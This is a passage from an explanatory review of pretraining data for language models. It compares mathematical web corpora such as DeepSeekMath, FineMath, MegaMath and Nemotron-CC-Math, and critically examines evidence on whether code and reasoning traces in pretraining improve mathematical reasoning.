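2. Score every page with the classifier and keep the highest-ranked. In the first round, the team kept the top 40 billion tokens.
3. Group all the pages by website. If the classifier has picked more than 10 per cent of a site's pages, treat the site as mathematical.
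4. Have people mark which parts of these sites contain mathematics, such as the question pages of MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians. Add the pages there that the classifier missed to the positive examples.
5. Train a new classifier on the larger set of examples and start again.

Steps 3 and 4 are there because a classifier trained on OpenWebMath mainly finds pages that look like OpenWebMath. The pages it missed on a mathematical site contain mathematics in a style it did not recognise, so training the next classifier on them broadens the range of styles it can recognise.

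After four rounds the team had 35.5 million pages with 120 billion tokens, about seven times as many as in Minerva's web pages. It stopped because the third round had already found nearly 98 per cent of what the fourth found. The loop may still have missed mathematics on sites where it never picked more than a tenth of the pages. The team also removed text that shared 10 consecutive words with a benchmark question, a stricter limit than the usual 13.

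### Five models on equal budgets

Shao and colleagues compared the new corpus with earlier ones by training a separate copy of a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on each corpus for 150 billion tokens. They had to repeat the smaller corpora many times to reach that total. MMLU-STEM is the part of MMLU that covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Scores are in per cent.

| Corpus | Size in billion tokens | Epochs | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-STEM |
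|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 2.9 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
| MathPile | 8.9 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 15.7 |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 | 11 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 29.6 |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeekMath | 120.2 | 1.2 | 23.8 | 13.6 | 33.1 |

(DeepSeek splits text into tokens differently, so its count for OpenWebMath is lower than 14.7 billion.)

A larger supply of fresh text could explain these differences, though more compute could not. Shao and colleagues therefore compared the models again after 50 billion tokens, when the Proof-Pile-2 model had made about one pass through its text. The DeepSeekMath model was already ahead, so its pages seem to be better on average as well as more numerous. The data cannot separate quality from quantity for OpenWebMath, because its model had made almost four passes through the text by then.

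MathPile, which is more than 85 per cent research papers, gave the model no clear gain. Shao and colleagues found the same with a second collection of papers three times as large. Training on 40 billion tokens of MathPile lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 29.0 to 23.6, and training it instead on the same amount of the second collection lowered the score to 28.1. These results raise doubts about Minerva's recipe, in which papers made up half of the technical text. The reason may be that papers tend to state results and skip the elementary steps that GSM8K and MATH require. Shao and colleagues caution that papers might still help larger models or work better in a mixture, and they used papers for 10 per cent of their own final model's training text.

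### A small model against Minerva

The final model, DeepSeekMath 7B, started from a model trained mainly on code, because the team's small experiments suggested that this was a better base for mathematics than a general model. It then trained on another 500 billion tokens. The new corpus supplied 56 per cent of them, so the model trained on each page a little over twice. The rest was code, papers and general web text.

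| Model | Tokens of continued pretraining | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 164 billion | 16.2 | 14.1 | 35.6 |
| Minerva 62B | 109 billion | 52.4 | 27.6 | 53.9 |
| Minerva 540B | 26 billion | 58.8 | 33.6 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 500 billion | 64.2 | 36.2 | 56.5 |

DeepSeekMath 7B beat the largest Minerva, a model 77 times its size, on both mathematics tests. It trailed Minerva by 7.4 points on MMLU-STEM and by 2.2 points on a set of undergraduate science problems, where a large model's broader knowledge presumably helps.

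The difference in size makes the result look more dramatic than it is. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe their largest model as highly undertrained, since it saw only 26 billion tokens of the new text, less than one full pass. The extra training raised its GSM8K score by just 2.3 points from PaLM's 56.5. By the standard formula, that model's continued pretraining took about 8 × 10²² FLOPs and DeepSeekMath's took about 2 × 10²². DeepSeek still used only about a quarter of the compute, but the teams also started from different models, and DeepSeek's had already been trained on a great deal of code.

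### How extraction loses formulas

Mathematicians usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which one half is `\frac{1}{2}`. Many websites put this code in the page between markers such as dollar signs, and a script called MathJax turns it into a formula when a reader opens the page. Common Crawl saves the page before the script runs, so the formulas have no special tag, and an extraction program has to work out whether a dollar sign opens a formula or a price.

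Paster and colleagues found this kind of formula in the text of half the documents in OpenWebMath. Another 7 per cent had formulas in images, often with the LaTeX code in the image's address, and 3 per cent used MathML, a set of tags for mathematics. They suspect that Google avoided the problem for Minerva by working from pages on which the scripts had already run.

Ordinary extraction tools are built to keep prose and discard menus, but they often discard mathematics too. Trafilatura, the extraction tool used for FineWeb, drops MathML formulas altogether. A sentence such as "if *x*² = 9, then *x* is 3 or −3" can come out as "if, then is or". A quality filter may then remove the whole page, because text with missing formulas resembles poor writing. Paster and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the words that tend to surround formulas, so that they could keep a technical page even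 if they had found no formula on it.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaMath*, tested how much the lost formulas matter by continuing the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model on two versions of the mathematical pages from one 2024 snapshot, for 15 billion tokens each. The model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 11.2 per cent to 22.0 with plain Trafilatura, and to 23.8 when formulas were converted to LaTeX before extraction. Converting formulas therefore added 1.8 points, compared with the 10.8 gained with plain Trafilatura. The experiment may understate the benefit of converting formulas, since those between dollar signs probably survived plain Trafilatura as ordinary text, and school word problems like those in GSM8K contain few formulas.

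### Nemotron-CC-Math

By 2025 there were several open collections of mathematical web pages. MegaMath has 264 billion tokens of English web pages and another 15 billion in Web-Pro, a version cleaned up by a language model. MegaMath is the main mathematics source for a later open model, according to *K2-V2* (2025). The Hugging Face team behind *SmolLM2* (2025) made FineMath after trying two existing collections and finding the resulting scores far too low. They had Llama 3 grade pages with a prompt that gave one point for any mathematical content, a second for logical reasoning, and a third for clear step-by-step solutions at school or early university level. The third criterion nearly describes GSM8K and MATH. FineMath also uses OpenWebMath's extraction method, as *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) notes, and therefore has the same weaknesses.

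*Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, August 2025) describes how NVIDIA extracted text again from the original pages. Only very simple classifiers are practical to run on all of Common Crawl, and when the team tried to make one find more mathematics, it also let in far more junk. The team therefore took the addresses of pages that OpenWebMath, FineMath, MegaMath and a fourth collection had already selected, and fetched the 230 million originals from 98 snapshots.

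Nemotron-CC-Math opened each page in Lynx, a text-only browser. Lynx follows the page's layout instructions, so formulas stay in place and code stays indented, roughly as a reader would see them, but it also keeps every menu and footer. Phi-4 then removed the clutter and rewrote all formulas in one style of LaTeX. Its instructions were to keep all code and mathematics and to leave any questions on the page unanswered.

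FineMath's classifier scored the cleaned pages from 1 to 5, and the team kept those that scored 3 or more. Removing duplicates and pages too similar to test questions left 133 billion tokens. A stricter version, limited to pages that scored 4 or 5, has 52 billion tokens, compared with 9.6 billion in the equivalent part of FineMath.

To check the cleaning, the team had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 grade 100 pages found in all four main collections, on a scale from 0 to 3. Nemotron-CC-Math scored 2.55 for preserving mathematics, ahead of FineMath at 2.31, OpenWebMath at 2.28 and MegaMath at 1.85. It scored lower than FineMath and OpenWebMath for faithfulness to the page, because Phi-4 had also condensed and reworded some of the text. Nemotron-CC-Math had an advantage in this test because the grader compared every version with the Lynx text, and it is the only collection made from that text.

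Cleaning text with a language model has its own risks. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found documents in MegaMath's Web-Pro that repeat a sentence such as "The angle will be calculated and displayed" for pages. These documents had mathematics scores of at least 0.99 out of 1.

### Scores at 100 and 300 billion tokens

NVIDIA tested the corpora by further training copies of an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens, including mathematics and code. Each copy trained on another 100 or 300 billion tokens, with 30 per cent from the mathematics corpus under test and 70 per cent from a fixed mix of other sources. The shorter runs used the smaller, higher-quality versions of the corpora.

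MBPP is a set of short Python tasks like HumanEval's, and MBPP+ checks much the same tasks with more test cases.

| Corpus | Tokens | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM | HumanEval | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 100 billion | 29.2 | 71.4 | 58.8 | 37.1 | 53.1 | 43.8 |
| MegaMath Web-Pro | 100 billion | 34.0 | 73.5 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 52.5 | 46.0 |
| FineMath 4+ | 100 billion | 35.8 | 76.0 | 61.6 | 37.8 | 53.4 | 28.9 |
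| Nemotron-CC-Math 4+ | 100 billion | 40.6 | 76.3 | 62.7 | 38.9 | 53.5 | 45.1 |
| OpenWebMath | 300 billion | 34.2 | 76.4 | 59.2 | 38.3 | 52.2 | 37.6 |
| MegaMath Web | 300 billion | 31.6 | 78.2 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 53.1 | 38.9 |
| FineMath 3+ | 300 billion | 34.6 | 79.5 | 62.3 | 37.8 | 57.6 | 29.2 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math 3+ | 300 billion | 44.2 | 80.1 | 64.3 | 40.3 | 56.2 | 43.5 |

The clearest result is on MATH in the longer runs, where Nemotron-CC-Math beat FineMath by 9.6 points. All the MATH scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions and a standard error of about 2 points. The 9.6-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, but the 4.8-point gap in the shorter runs could partly be chance. MATH scores ranged from 36.6 to 40.6 across four language models used as the cleaner, with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 giving the lowest score.

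The lead over FineMath on GSM8K is only 0.3 and 0.6 points, well within the noise. That fits the idea that the new corpus helps by preserving formulas, which are common in MATH but rare in GSM8K. On MMLU-STEM, which has about 3,000 questions, the lead is also small, at 1.1 and 2.0 points.

The corpora had equal training budgets but different amounts of fresh text. In the longer runs, the model trained on 90 billion tokens of mathematics. That meant about six passes through OpenWebMath and nearly three through FineMath 3+, but only two-thirds of Nemotron-CC-Math and a third of MegaMath Web, with no repeats. Repetition may have lowered OpenWebMath's results, since six epochs is past the point where repeated text loses much of its value, but it should have had little effect on FineMath 3+. Fresh text alone did not ensure a good result either, as MegaMath Web had the lowest MATH score of the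 four.

### Code inside mathematical pages

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had not set out to collect code, but their corpus also gave the highest HumanEval scores at both lengths. They attribute the gain to code snippets, which earlier collections often lost or damaged. These snippets appear on about 4.3 million pages in the 133-billion-token corpus and 1.4 million in the stricter version.

One of their examples is a blog post on multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros. The author gives a slow solution in Java and then a faster one that skips the zeros. The OpenWebMath version keeps the sentence introducing the slow solution but loses the code after it. The Nemotron-CC-Math version has both programs, complete and correctly indented. Losing indentation matters even more in Python, the language of HumanEval, because indentation determines what a Python program does.

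The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by removing the pages with code and retraining. These pages make up about 4 per cent of the corpus and only a little over 1 per cent of the text in each run, and the training mix already contained code from other sources. The gain is also small. The 2-point lead on HumanEval in the longer runs is about three problems, and on MBPP the FineMath model did slightly better than the Nemotron-CC-Math model.

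The paper's largest gain on code, 14.3 points over FineMath on MBPP+, is probably not real. The FineMath model has the highest score in the table on MBPP but one of the two lowest on MBPP+, which covers nearly the same tasks. The FineMath models score 25 to 28 points lower on MBPP+ than on MBPP, while the other models score 7 to 15 points lower. The cause is more likely a problem with the format of the FineMath models' answers than weaker Python ability. In the longer runs, the gains on MBPP+ over the other two corpora are 4.6 and 5.9 points.

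### Extra tokens or better tokens

Comparing a model with its own earlier version, as with Minerva and PaLM, cannot separate the effect of more training from that of different text. Shao and colleagues tested the two separately on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. After another 400 billion tokens of general text, its GSM8K score was still 2.9 per cent and its MATH score rose only from 3.0 to 3.2 per cent. When the same model was instead trained on 150 billion tokens from an earlier version of the mathematics corpus, it scored 20.5 and 13.1 per cent. Extra tokens alone therefore explain almost none of the gain on these tests, at least for a small model.

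DeepSeekMath 7B scored 54.9 on MMLU, 12 points above the code model from which it started, and Shao and colleagues present this as a benefit of training on mathematics. But they started from a version of the code model saved just before the final phase of its training, in which developers lower the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made to the parameters at each step) and models usually improve a good deal. The finished code model scored 49.1 without any of the new mathematics, so completing its ordinary training would have produced about half of the 12-point gain.

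NVIDIA's runs avoid both problems because every copy of the model was trained on the same number of tokens with the same schedule. But the paper's table doesn't include the starting model, so it ranks the corpora without showing how much any of them improved the results. The runs also cover only the last 1 to 3 per cent of the model's training, so they help in choosing between corpora but show little about the value of mathematics in a full pretraining run.

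The rankings also need some caution, because each team's own corpus tends to win. Zhou and colleagues found that MegaMath's Web-Pro clearly beat both versions of FineMath, using a 1-billion-parameter model and 55 billion tokens. In NVIDIA's runs, FineMath 4+ beat Web-Pro by 1.8 points on MATH and 2.5 on GSM8K. Different models and prompts could account for the reversal. Developers also make dozens of choices about filters and prompts while watching their scores on the same few tests, which favours their own data.

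As a precaution against this, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* compared sources of mathematics in 19 short runs totalling 130 billion tokens, and used only 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions when deciding what to include.

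## Does code in pretraining improve reasoning?

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found hints that mathematical web pages make a model slightly better at programming. Many developers also believe that training on code makes a model better at reasoning about things other than programs. This is plausible because a program sets out a procedure in explicit steps with little ambiguity. Meta raised the share of code in its pretraining mix from 4.5 per cent for Llama 2 to 17 per cent for Llama 3, as Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *To Code, or Not to Code?* Until 2025, most experiments seemed to support the idea, but a 2026 study found that code lowers scores on hard mathematics when the number of training tokens stays the same.

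### The older evidence for code

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters each. One was PanGu, an existing model trained on 100 gigabytes of text. They trained the other on a similar 100 gigabytes of text plus 50 gigabytes of Python files. The table gives the accuracy of both in per cent, with a larger PanGu model for comparison.

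| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion parameters | Text and code, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic exam | 36.4 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
| Chinese bar exam | 27.0 | 28.7 | 27.0 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 46.1 | 45.2 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| Judging whether code answers a question | 47.0 | 50.5 | 46.9 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that code improves general reasoning. But the logic scores are consistent with a test of 22 questions, on which a 4.5-point gain is one extra correct answer, and the gain on science is 0.1 points. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the model with code also saw more tokens, about 42 billion against 26.5 billion, and that the two models differed in some design and training settings. The advantage mostly vanished when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned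 both models on the same instructions. The one pretrained with code was then 1 point ahead on the bar exam, level on logic and about 1.5 points behind on science and analogies.

Aryabumi and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, removed the difference in training length by training six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. The average score on 11 tests of "natural language reasoning" peaked at 25 per cent code, a relative gain of 3.4 per cent over the model trained without code. If that model scored about 49 per cent, as a similar model with longer training did, the gain is less than 2 percentage points. Training on code alone lowered the average by 18.3 per cent. Scores on factual knowledge fell by 3.4 per cent at 25 per cent code and by 31 per cent at 75 per cent code.

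The 11 tests cover reading comprehension, elementary science and common sense, and include HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Easy. None tests mathematics, so the often-repeated figure of 25 per cent is weak evidence about mathematical reasoning.

The Cohere team also varied when in training each model received code, training each on 400 billion tokens in all. The team then ran a "cooldown" of 40 billion more tokens, with a lower learning rate and more high-quality text, including mathematics and instructions. Code made up 20 per cent of the cooldown data.

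| Main training | Share of code | Reasoning score before cooldown | After cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text throughout | 0 per cent | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Half code, half text throughout | 50 per cent | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Half code, then nearly all text | 30 per cent | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| All code, then nearly all text | 55 per cent | 53.3 | 52.1 |

Before the cooldown, all three models trained with code were ahead of the text-only model, by up to 4.3 points. Afterwards, only one was still ahead, by 0.8 points. The text-only model was first trained on code during the cooldown, and those 8 billion tokens made up less than 2 per cent of its training. Either a small amount of code late in training gives nearly the full benefit, or the other material in the cooldown gives much the same benefit.

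The team's only mathematics result is on GSM8K, where including code at every stage raised the score from 2.9 to 4.1 per cent. This is a relative gain of 42 per cent, or about 16 more correct answers out of 1,319.

Petty and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 374-million-parameter models, training five for each mixture to reduce the effect of chance. In one set of runs, code replaced some of the text while the total stayed at 132 billion tokens. In another, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added up to the same amount of code. More code improved arithmetic and tasks with a formal output, such as translating a sentence into logical notation. It could also lower scores on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world.

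### Code as preparation for mathematics

The strongest older evidence about mathematics comes from DeepSeek. Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of mathematics alone and compared it with three runs that were also trained on 400 billion tokens of general text or code. In one test, they let the models solve GSM8K problems by writing Python programs.

| Continued pretraining | GSM8K | MATH | GSM8K with Python | MMLU | HumanEval |
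|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 32.3 | 11.6 |
| 400 billion tokens of general text, then mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 12.8 |
| 400 billion tokens of code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 12.2 |
| 400 billion tokens of code mixed with the mathematics | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 33.5 | 29.3 |

Code was better preparation than general text, by 2.8 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. The GSM8K gap is a little under two standard errors, so chance could explain it, but the 3.1-point gap on MMLU is too large to be chance. Compared with training on mathematics alone, adding 400 billion tokens of code raised scores by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH but took nearly four times the compute.

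When the team mixed the code and the mathematics together, the model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than one trained on the same amount of mathematics alone. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model with 1.3 billion parameters is too small to learn both at once. Mixing did preserve the ability to program, whereas the model trained on code first fell from 25.0 to 12.2 per cent on HumanEval after it was trained on mathematics. The mixed model was also the best at solving word problems with Python.

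### Separating programs from explained code

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies defined code too broadly. They divided a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens into seven domains: web pages, code, code mixed with natural language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text.

The code domain contains only standalone programs, mainly from GitHub. The team removed comments and explanations, then kept only the files in which code still made up more than 60 per cent. The mixed domain contains notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other documents that alternate between code and prose, often about mathematics, finance or science.

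Standalone code and pages that mix code with explanation could teach a model different things. A code file might contain only a function that computes compound interest, while a forum answer might also explain why interest compounds, derive the formula and check the function on an example. If researchers remove both kinds of text and the model gets worse at mathematics, they cannot tell whether losing the code or the explanations caused the decline. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed only standalone code and kept the mixed pages.

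They trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer splits this block into many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones (two in the settings the paper lists) and to one shared expert that processes every token. The main model has 64 experts, and the team repeated the experiment with 32 and 16 experts and with dense models of 5 billion and 1 billion parameters.

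The comparison holds the training budget fixed. One model trained on all seven domains, a second on everything except standalone code, and a third on everything except mathematics. The team raised the shares of the remaining domains in proportion to fill the gap. If code makes up 20 per cent of the mix and mathematics 10 per cent, removing the code multiplies every other share by 1.25. The model without code then gets 12.5 per cent mathematics, as well as more mixed pages. Part of any gain on mathematics tests comes from that extra material, and Zhao and colleagues describe the result as competition for a limited budget.

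The models were probably trained on only a small part of the 10 trillion tokens. The listed settings are 24,000 training steps with 2,048 sequences each, or about 49 million sequences. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, a common length, that would be about 200 billion tokens, roughly as many as in Cohere's experiment.

### Results with and without code

The main model's average score on the mathematics tests was 14.38 per cent lower with code than without it. Code raised its GSM8K score by 0.4 per cent, but lowered its MATH score by 22.64 per cent and its score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, by 47.16 per cent. Code also lowered its scores on the common-sense tests PIQA and HellaSwag by a little over 2 per cent each.

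These figures must be relative changes, not percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also report that adding mathematics to the mix raised scores on CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, by 37.11 per cent. In the paper's results, the four smaller models score between 1.17 and 5.85 per cent on CodeForces, so the gain cannot be 37 points. With 32 experts, adding mathematics raised the score from 3.93 to 5.62 per cent, a gain of 1.7 points, or 43 per cent.

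The same table shows what code did in points.

| Model | Standalone code in the mix | GSM8K | MATH 500 | OlympiadBench | Average of mathematics tests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | yes | 54.6 | 26.4 | 10.2 | 36.2 | 47.0 |
| 32 experts | no | 56.5 | 33.6 | 9.3 | 38.5 | 17.7 |
| 16 experts | yes | 46.4 | 24.0 | 14.2 | 31.6 | 57.9 |
| 16 experts | no | 49.7 | 27.0 | 10.8 | 32.9 | 46.8 |
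| Dense, 5 billion parameters | yes | 64.6 | 38.0 | 15.6 | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | no | 63.1 | 45.4 | 12.9 | 46.6 | 25.0 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | yes | 27.0 | 22.8 | 4.2 | 20.1 | 24.4 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | no | 29.6 | 25.6 | 0.6 | 25.1 | 2.4 |

The average mathematics score was 1.3 to 5.0 points lower with code. The main model's 14.38 per cent drop would be about 5 or 6 points if its average was similar to the 32-expert model's. On MATH 500, scores were 2.8 to 7.4 points lower with code. A single 3-point gap on 500 questions could be chance, but drops in all four comparisons, averaging 5.1 points, are hard to explain by chance.

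The 47 per cent loss on OlympiadBench is much less reliable. All four smaller models scored higher on that test with code, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. When scores are this low, a few questions can produce a large percentage gain or loss.

The effects of mathematics on programming are no more consistent. The CodeForces gain appears only in the 32-expert model. Two of the other models scored the same with and without mathematics, and the 5-billion-parameter model scored 5.85 without it and 1.17 with it. Eight of the table's twelve models scored exactly 1.17, which looks like the lowest score in practice.

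Zhao and colleagues also report that mathematics lowered CruxEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, by 17.30 per cent. The four smaller models score between 12 and 36 per cent with or without mathematics, so a loss of that size would be 2 to 6 points, but all four gained 1.0 to 4.8 points from mathematics. The table also contains apparent copying errors, such as identical MMLU scores for the 16-expert and 32-expert models, so small differences in it are weak evidence.

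In every model, removing code cut the HumanEval score by 11 to 29 points, and removing mathematics cut MATH 500 by 15 to 26 points and GSM8K by 16 to 29. Code lowers mathematics scores only modestly by comparison.

### Mathematics that is laid out like code

Since bare programs did not help with mathematics, Zhao and colleagues looked for what makes mathematical text useful. They suspected it was visible structure, such as numbered steps, separate cases and a final check. They call texts with this structure "cognitive scaffolds".

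To find them, the team trained a fastText classifier to tell code from prose, using 200,000 code samples and 200,000 ordinary web texts. They then ran it over the mathematics corpus and selected the texts it rated most like code. An audit of a sample found no actual code. The selected texts average 2,821 in length, compared with 531 for the original corpus, and have 4.4 derivation steps instead of 3.4. More than half of their lines are indented, compared with almost none in the original.

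One example that the paper gives asks for every whole number *n* for which *n*² + *n* + 1 divides *n*⁵ + *n*² + 1. The solution has labelled steps:

1. Call the divisor *d*. Since *n*³ − 1 = (*n* − 1)*d*, the number *n*³ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *d*.
2. It follows that *n*⁵ can be replaced by *n*², and the condition becomes that *d* divides 2*n*² + 1.
3. Subtracting 2*d* leaves −2*n* − 1, so *d* must divide 2*n* + 1.
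4. For large *n*, *d* is bigger than 2*n* + 1, so only a few values need checking. The ones that work are −2, −1, 0 and 1.

The team replaced part of the mathematics in the mix with these texts, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56 per cent, with gains of 23.17 per cent on MATH, 30.05 per cent on a test of college mathematics and 47.78 per cent on OlympiadBench. Scores fell by 6.29 per cent on GSM8K, 2.00 per cent on CMath, a set of Chinese school problems, and about 1 per cent on programming. These changes are also relative. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a formal layout hinders a model on easy problems that it can solve directly in ordinary language.

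The experiment shows that the choice of mathematical text matters even when its quantity is fixed, but it does not isolate structure as the cause. The selected texts are also five times as long and probably harder, and the experiment did not include equally long texts chosen without the classifier. The corpus also contains synthetic mathematics, and a classifier that selects for orderly layout may favour solutions written by a language model.

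The gains on MATH and OlympiadBench are also almost equal to the losses that the team attributed to code on the same tests, 22.64 and 47.16 per cent. If both comparisons used the same baseline model and it scored low by chance, both effects would be exaggerated.

### Which documents influence an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took trained models and estimated which pretraining documents had made particular answers more or less likely. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

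Removing a document and training the model again would measure its influence exactly, but would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the result instead:

influence of document *x* = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*x*).

Here ∇*L*(*x*) describes how the loss on the document changes with each parameter, and ∇*f* describes how the log-probability of the model's answer does. *H* measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves, and so how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the other documents. A document with a score of 1 raises the log-probability of the answer by 1, which multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. For models this large, *H* has to be approximated.

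The team scored the influence of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, sampled from across pretraining. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero, although the sample did contain some of the answers. The influential documents for these questions tended to show the method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that calculated a slope in a formula or in code. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line.

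A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, which suggests that the models had learned a procedure they could apply to new numbers. Stack Exchange documents appeared among the most influential for mathematical questions about ten times as often as their share of the pretraining text would predict, and other code appeared about twice as often as its share would predict.

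Code was similarly over-represented among the documents that made the correct answers *less* likely. The study therefore shows that code strongly affects the model's answers to simple mathematics questions, but not that the net effect is positive. The study also sampled only 2.5 billion tokens, so it may have missed rare documents that mattered more. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant to the questions.

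*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. It found that the early training improved what the models learned later, which fits the view that models benefit from seeing procedures, whether or not they are written as code.

### Does the definition of code explain the disagreement?

The older studies defined code more broadly. Cohere's code data included markup languages such as Markdown and HTML, whose files are often mostly prose. The team also excluded everything on GitHub and Stack Exchange from its text-only data, so the model trained without code lacked a major source of code with explanations, whereas Zhao and colleagues kept such pages in every model's training data.

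Cohere's experiments give some support to this explanation. When the team replaced 15 per cent of a pure code dataset with GitHub discussions, Stack Exchange threads and notebooks, the reasoning score rose by 6.3 per cent in relative terms, while the programming score fell by 9.4 per cent. Replacing 20 per cent of the code with markup raised the reasoning score by 2.8 per cent. Petty and colleagues had also speculated that pairing code with a description of what it does might matter.

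Cohere's largest gain, however, came from replacing 10 per cent of the code with synthetic Python problems that a program had checked for correctness. This improved reasoning by 9 per cent and programming by 44.9 per cent. Good code may therefore help even without much surrounding prose, although the problems presumably included task descriptions.

The choice of tests only partly explains why the two studies' results differ. Cohere tested common sense and Zhao and colleagues mostly tested mathematics, but both used HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Adding code to pretraining did not improve any of Zhao's four smaller models on either test, and all four did 1.2 to 1.7 points worse on HellaSwag.

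The text that code replaces probably matters at least as much as how code is defined. In DeepSeek's two-stage runs, code replaced general text and the amount of mathematics stayed the same, whereas in Zhao's experiment code took tokens from every domain, including mathematics. For a mathematics test, code can be more useful than another 400 billion tokens of web pages but less useful than more mathematics. Code can also interfere with learning mathematics in a small model even when it displaces none, as in DeepSeek's mixed run.

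Zhao and colleagues attribute the older gains to text that combines code or mathematics with explanation. But they kept these mixed pages in every model and never removed them alone, so they did not measure what the pages contribute. Their evidence is stronger for the claim that standalone code does not improve mathematics at a fixed budget than for the claim that mixed text does.

Some developers already set separate shares for code and mathematics. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the pretraining mix for Laguna XS.2, a model designed mainly for coding, has 30.6 per cent raw code, 25.4 per cent synthetic text and code mixed with text, 25.2 per cent web pages and 9.0 per cent mathematics. An automatic method chose these shares. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model and 1.5 trillion tokens, a mix chosen this way gave a MATH score 25 per cent higher, in relative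 terms, than a mix the developers had set by hand, but slightly lowered several common-sense scores. The method changed many shares at once, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from any one of them.

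## Worked solutions in pretraining: NVIDIA's front-loading experiment

The mathematics and code discussed so far came mostly from web pages and repositories. Developers also have large collections of reasoning traces, in which a strong language model answers a question step by step, and have traditionally saved them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reasons to wait are that the best traces are scarce, a few billion tokens could easily have little effect among trillions of others, and too many solved problems might weaken a model's general abilities. But a model changes far more in pretraining than in fine-tuning, so it might learn to reason more thoroughly from traces included in pretraining.

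In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained four models from scratch, three with reasoning traces in the pretraining mix and one without, and followed them through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL).

### Four models with the same number of tokens

All four models had 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline model used only NVIDIA's general corpus of filtered web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, reasoning data in question-and-answer form replaced 20 per cent of that text, or 200 billion tokens. The team had two sets of reasoning data:

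- The large set has 336 billion tokens, of which 56 per cent is mathematics, 17 per cent code and 27 per cent science and general reasoning. Its solutions are short, about 550 tokens on average, and vary in quality.
- The small set has 1.2 million examples, and 71 per cent of it is mathematics. Strong models wrote the solutions, which average more than 10,000 tokens.

One model trained on the large set, one on the small set and one on both. The table shows their average percentage scores straight after pretraining. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The last column averages scores on ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the reading-comprehension test RACE.

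| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average | GSM8K and MATH 500 | MMLU and MMLU-Pro | Code | Common sense and reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 52.7 | 47.2 | 47.1 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Small set | 55.0 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 76.1 |
| Large set | 64.1 | 75.6 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 76.5 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 72.4 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 76.8 |

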